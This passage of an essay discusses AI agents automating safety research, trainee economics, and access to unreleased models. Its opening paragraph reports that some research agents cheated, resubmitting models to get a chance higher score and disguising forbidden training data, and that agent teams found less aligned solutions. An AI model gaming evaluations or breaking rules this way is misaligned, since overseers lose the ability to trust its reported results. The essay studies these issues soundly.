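The August study gives this argument some support. Of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, 39 involved cheating. In most of those cases, an agent resubmitted the same model hoping to get a higher score by chance, but some agents disguised training data that the rules forbade. Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the cases, so the true number may be higher. Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. In separate research, Anthropic found that teams of agents reached solutions that were more effective but less aligned than those of single agents.

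Both inferences can be right, because they apply to different work. Human direction added nothing in an experiment where agents could use tests to measure their progress. A new kind of failure has no such test, so somebody has to notice it, decide what counts as an example of it and build a test that the model can't recognise. Chen and colleagues imagine people choosing or building the tests, agents searching for methods, and people refining what the agents find. If a trainee learned to direct agents well enough to triple her output, her break-even point with the adviser would fall from four years to 2.4.

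A programme that believed this would spend less time teaching fellows to run standard experiments and more time teaching them to find errors in other people's. But researchers have mostly learned to recognise bad experiments by running experiments themselves. If employers give the routine work to agents, juniors will have fewer chances to learn this way, and training a good checker might take four years instead of two. That would delay the break-even point to eight years, by which time agents may also be able to do the checking.

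Cheap research labour could also make influence over AI companies more useful. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 agents train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the trained model scored 65% on a simulated-conversation test of alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released, although the Sonnet 5 agents had been optimising for that same test. Only Anthropic and people it trusted could run this experiment, because nobody else had the early version. Outside groups may soon be able to afford hundreds of automated researchers but still lack access to unreleased models.

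The agents also made progress quickly because each attempt took about half an hour. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only after a model has worked by itself for days, and Chen and colleagues worry that safety research on such behaviour will advance more slowly than capabilities. Adding agents wouldn't shorten the tests for this behaviour, so somebody would have to persuade the developer to wait for the results.
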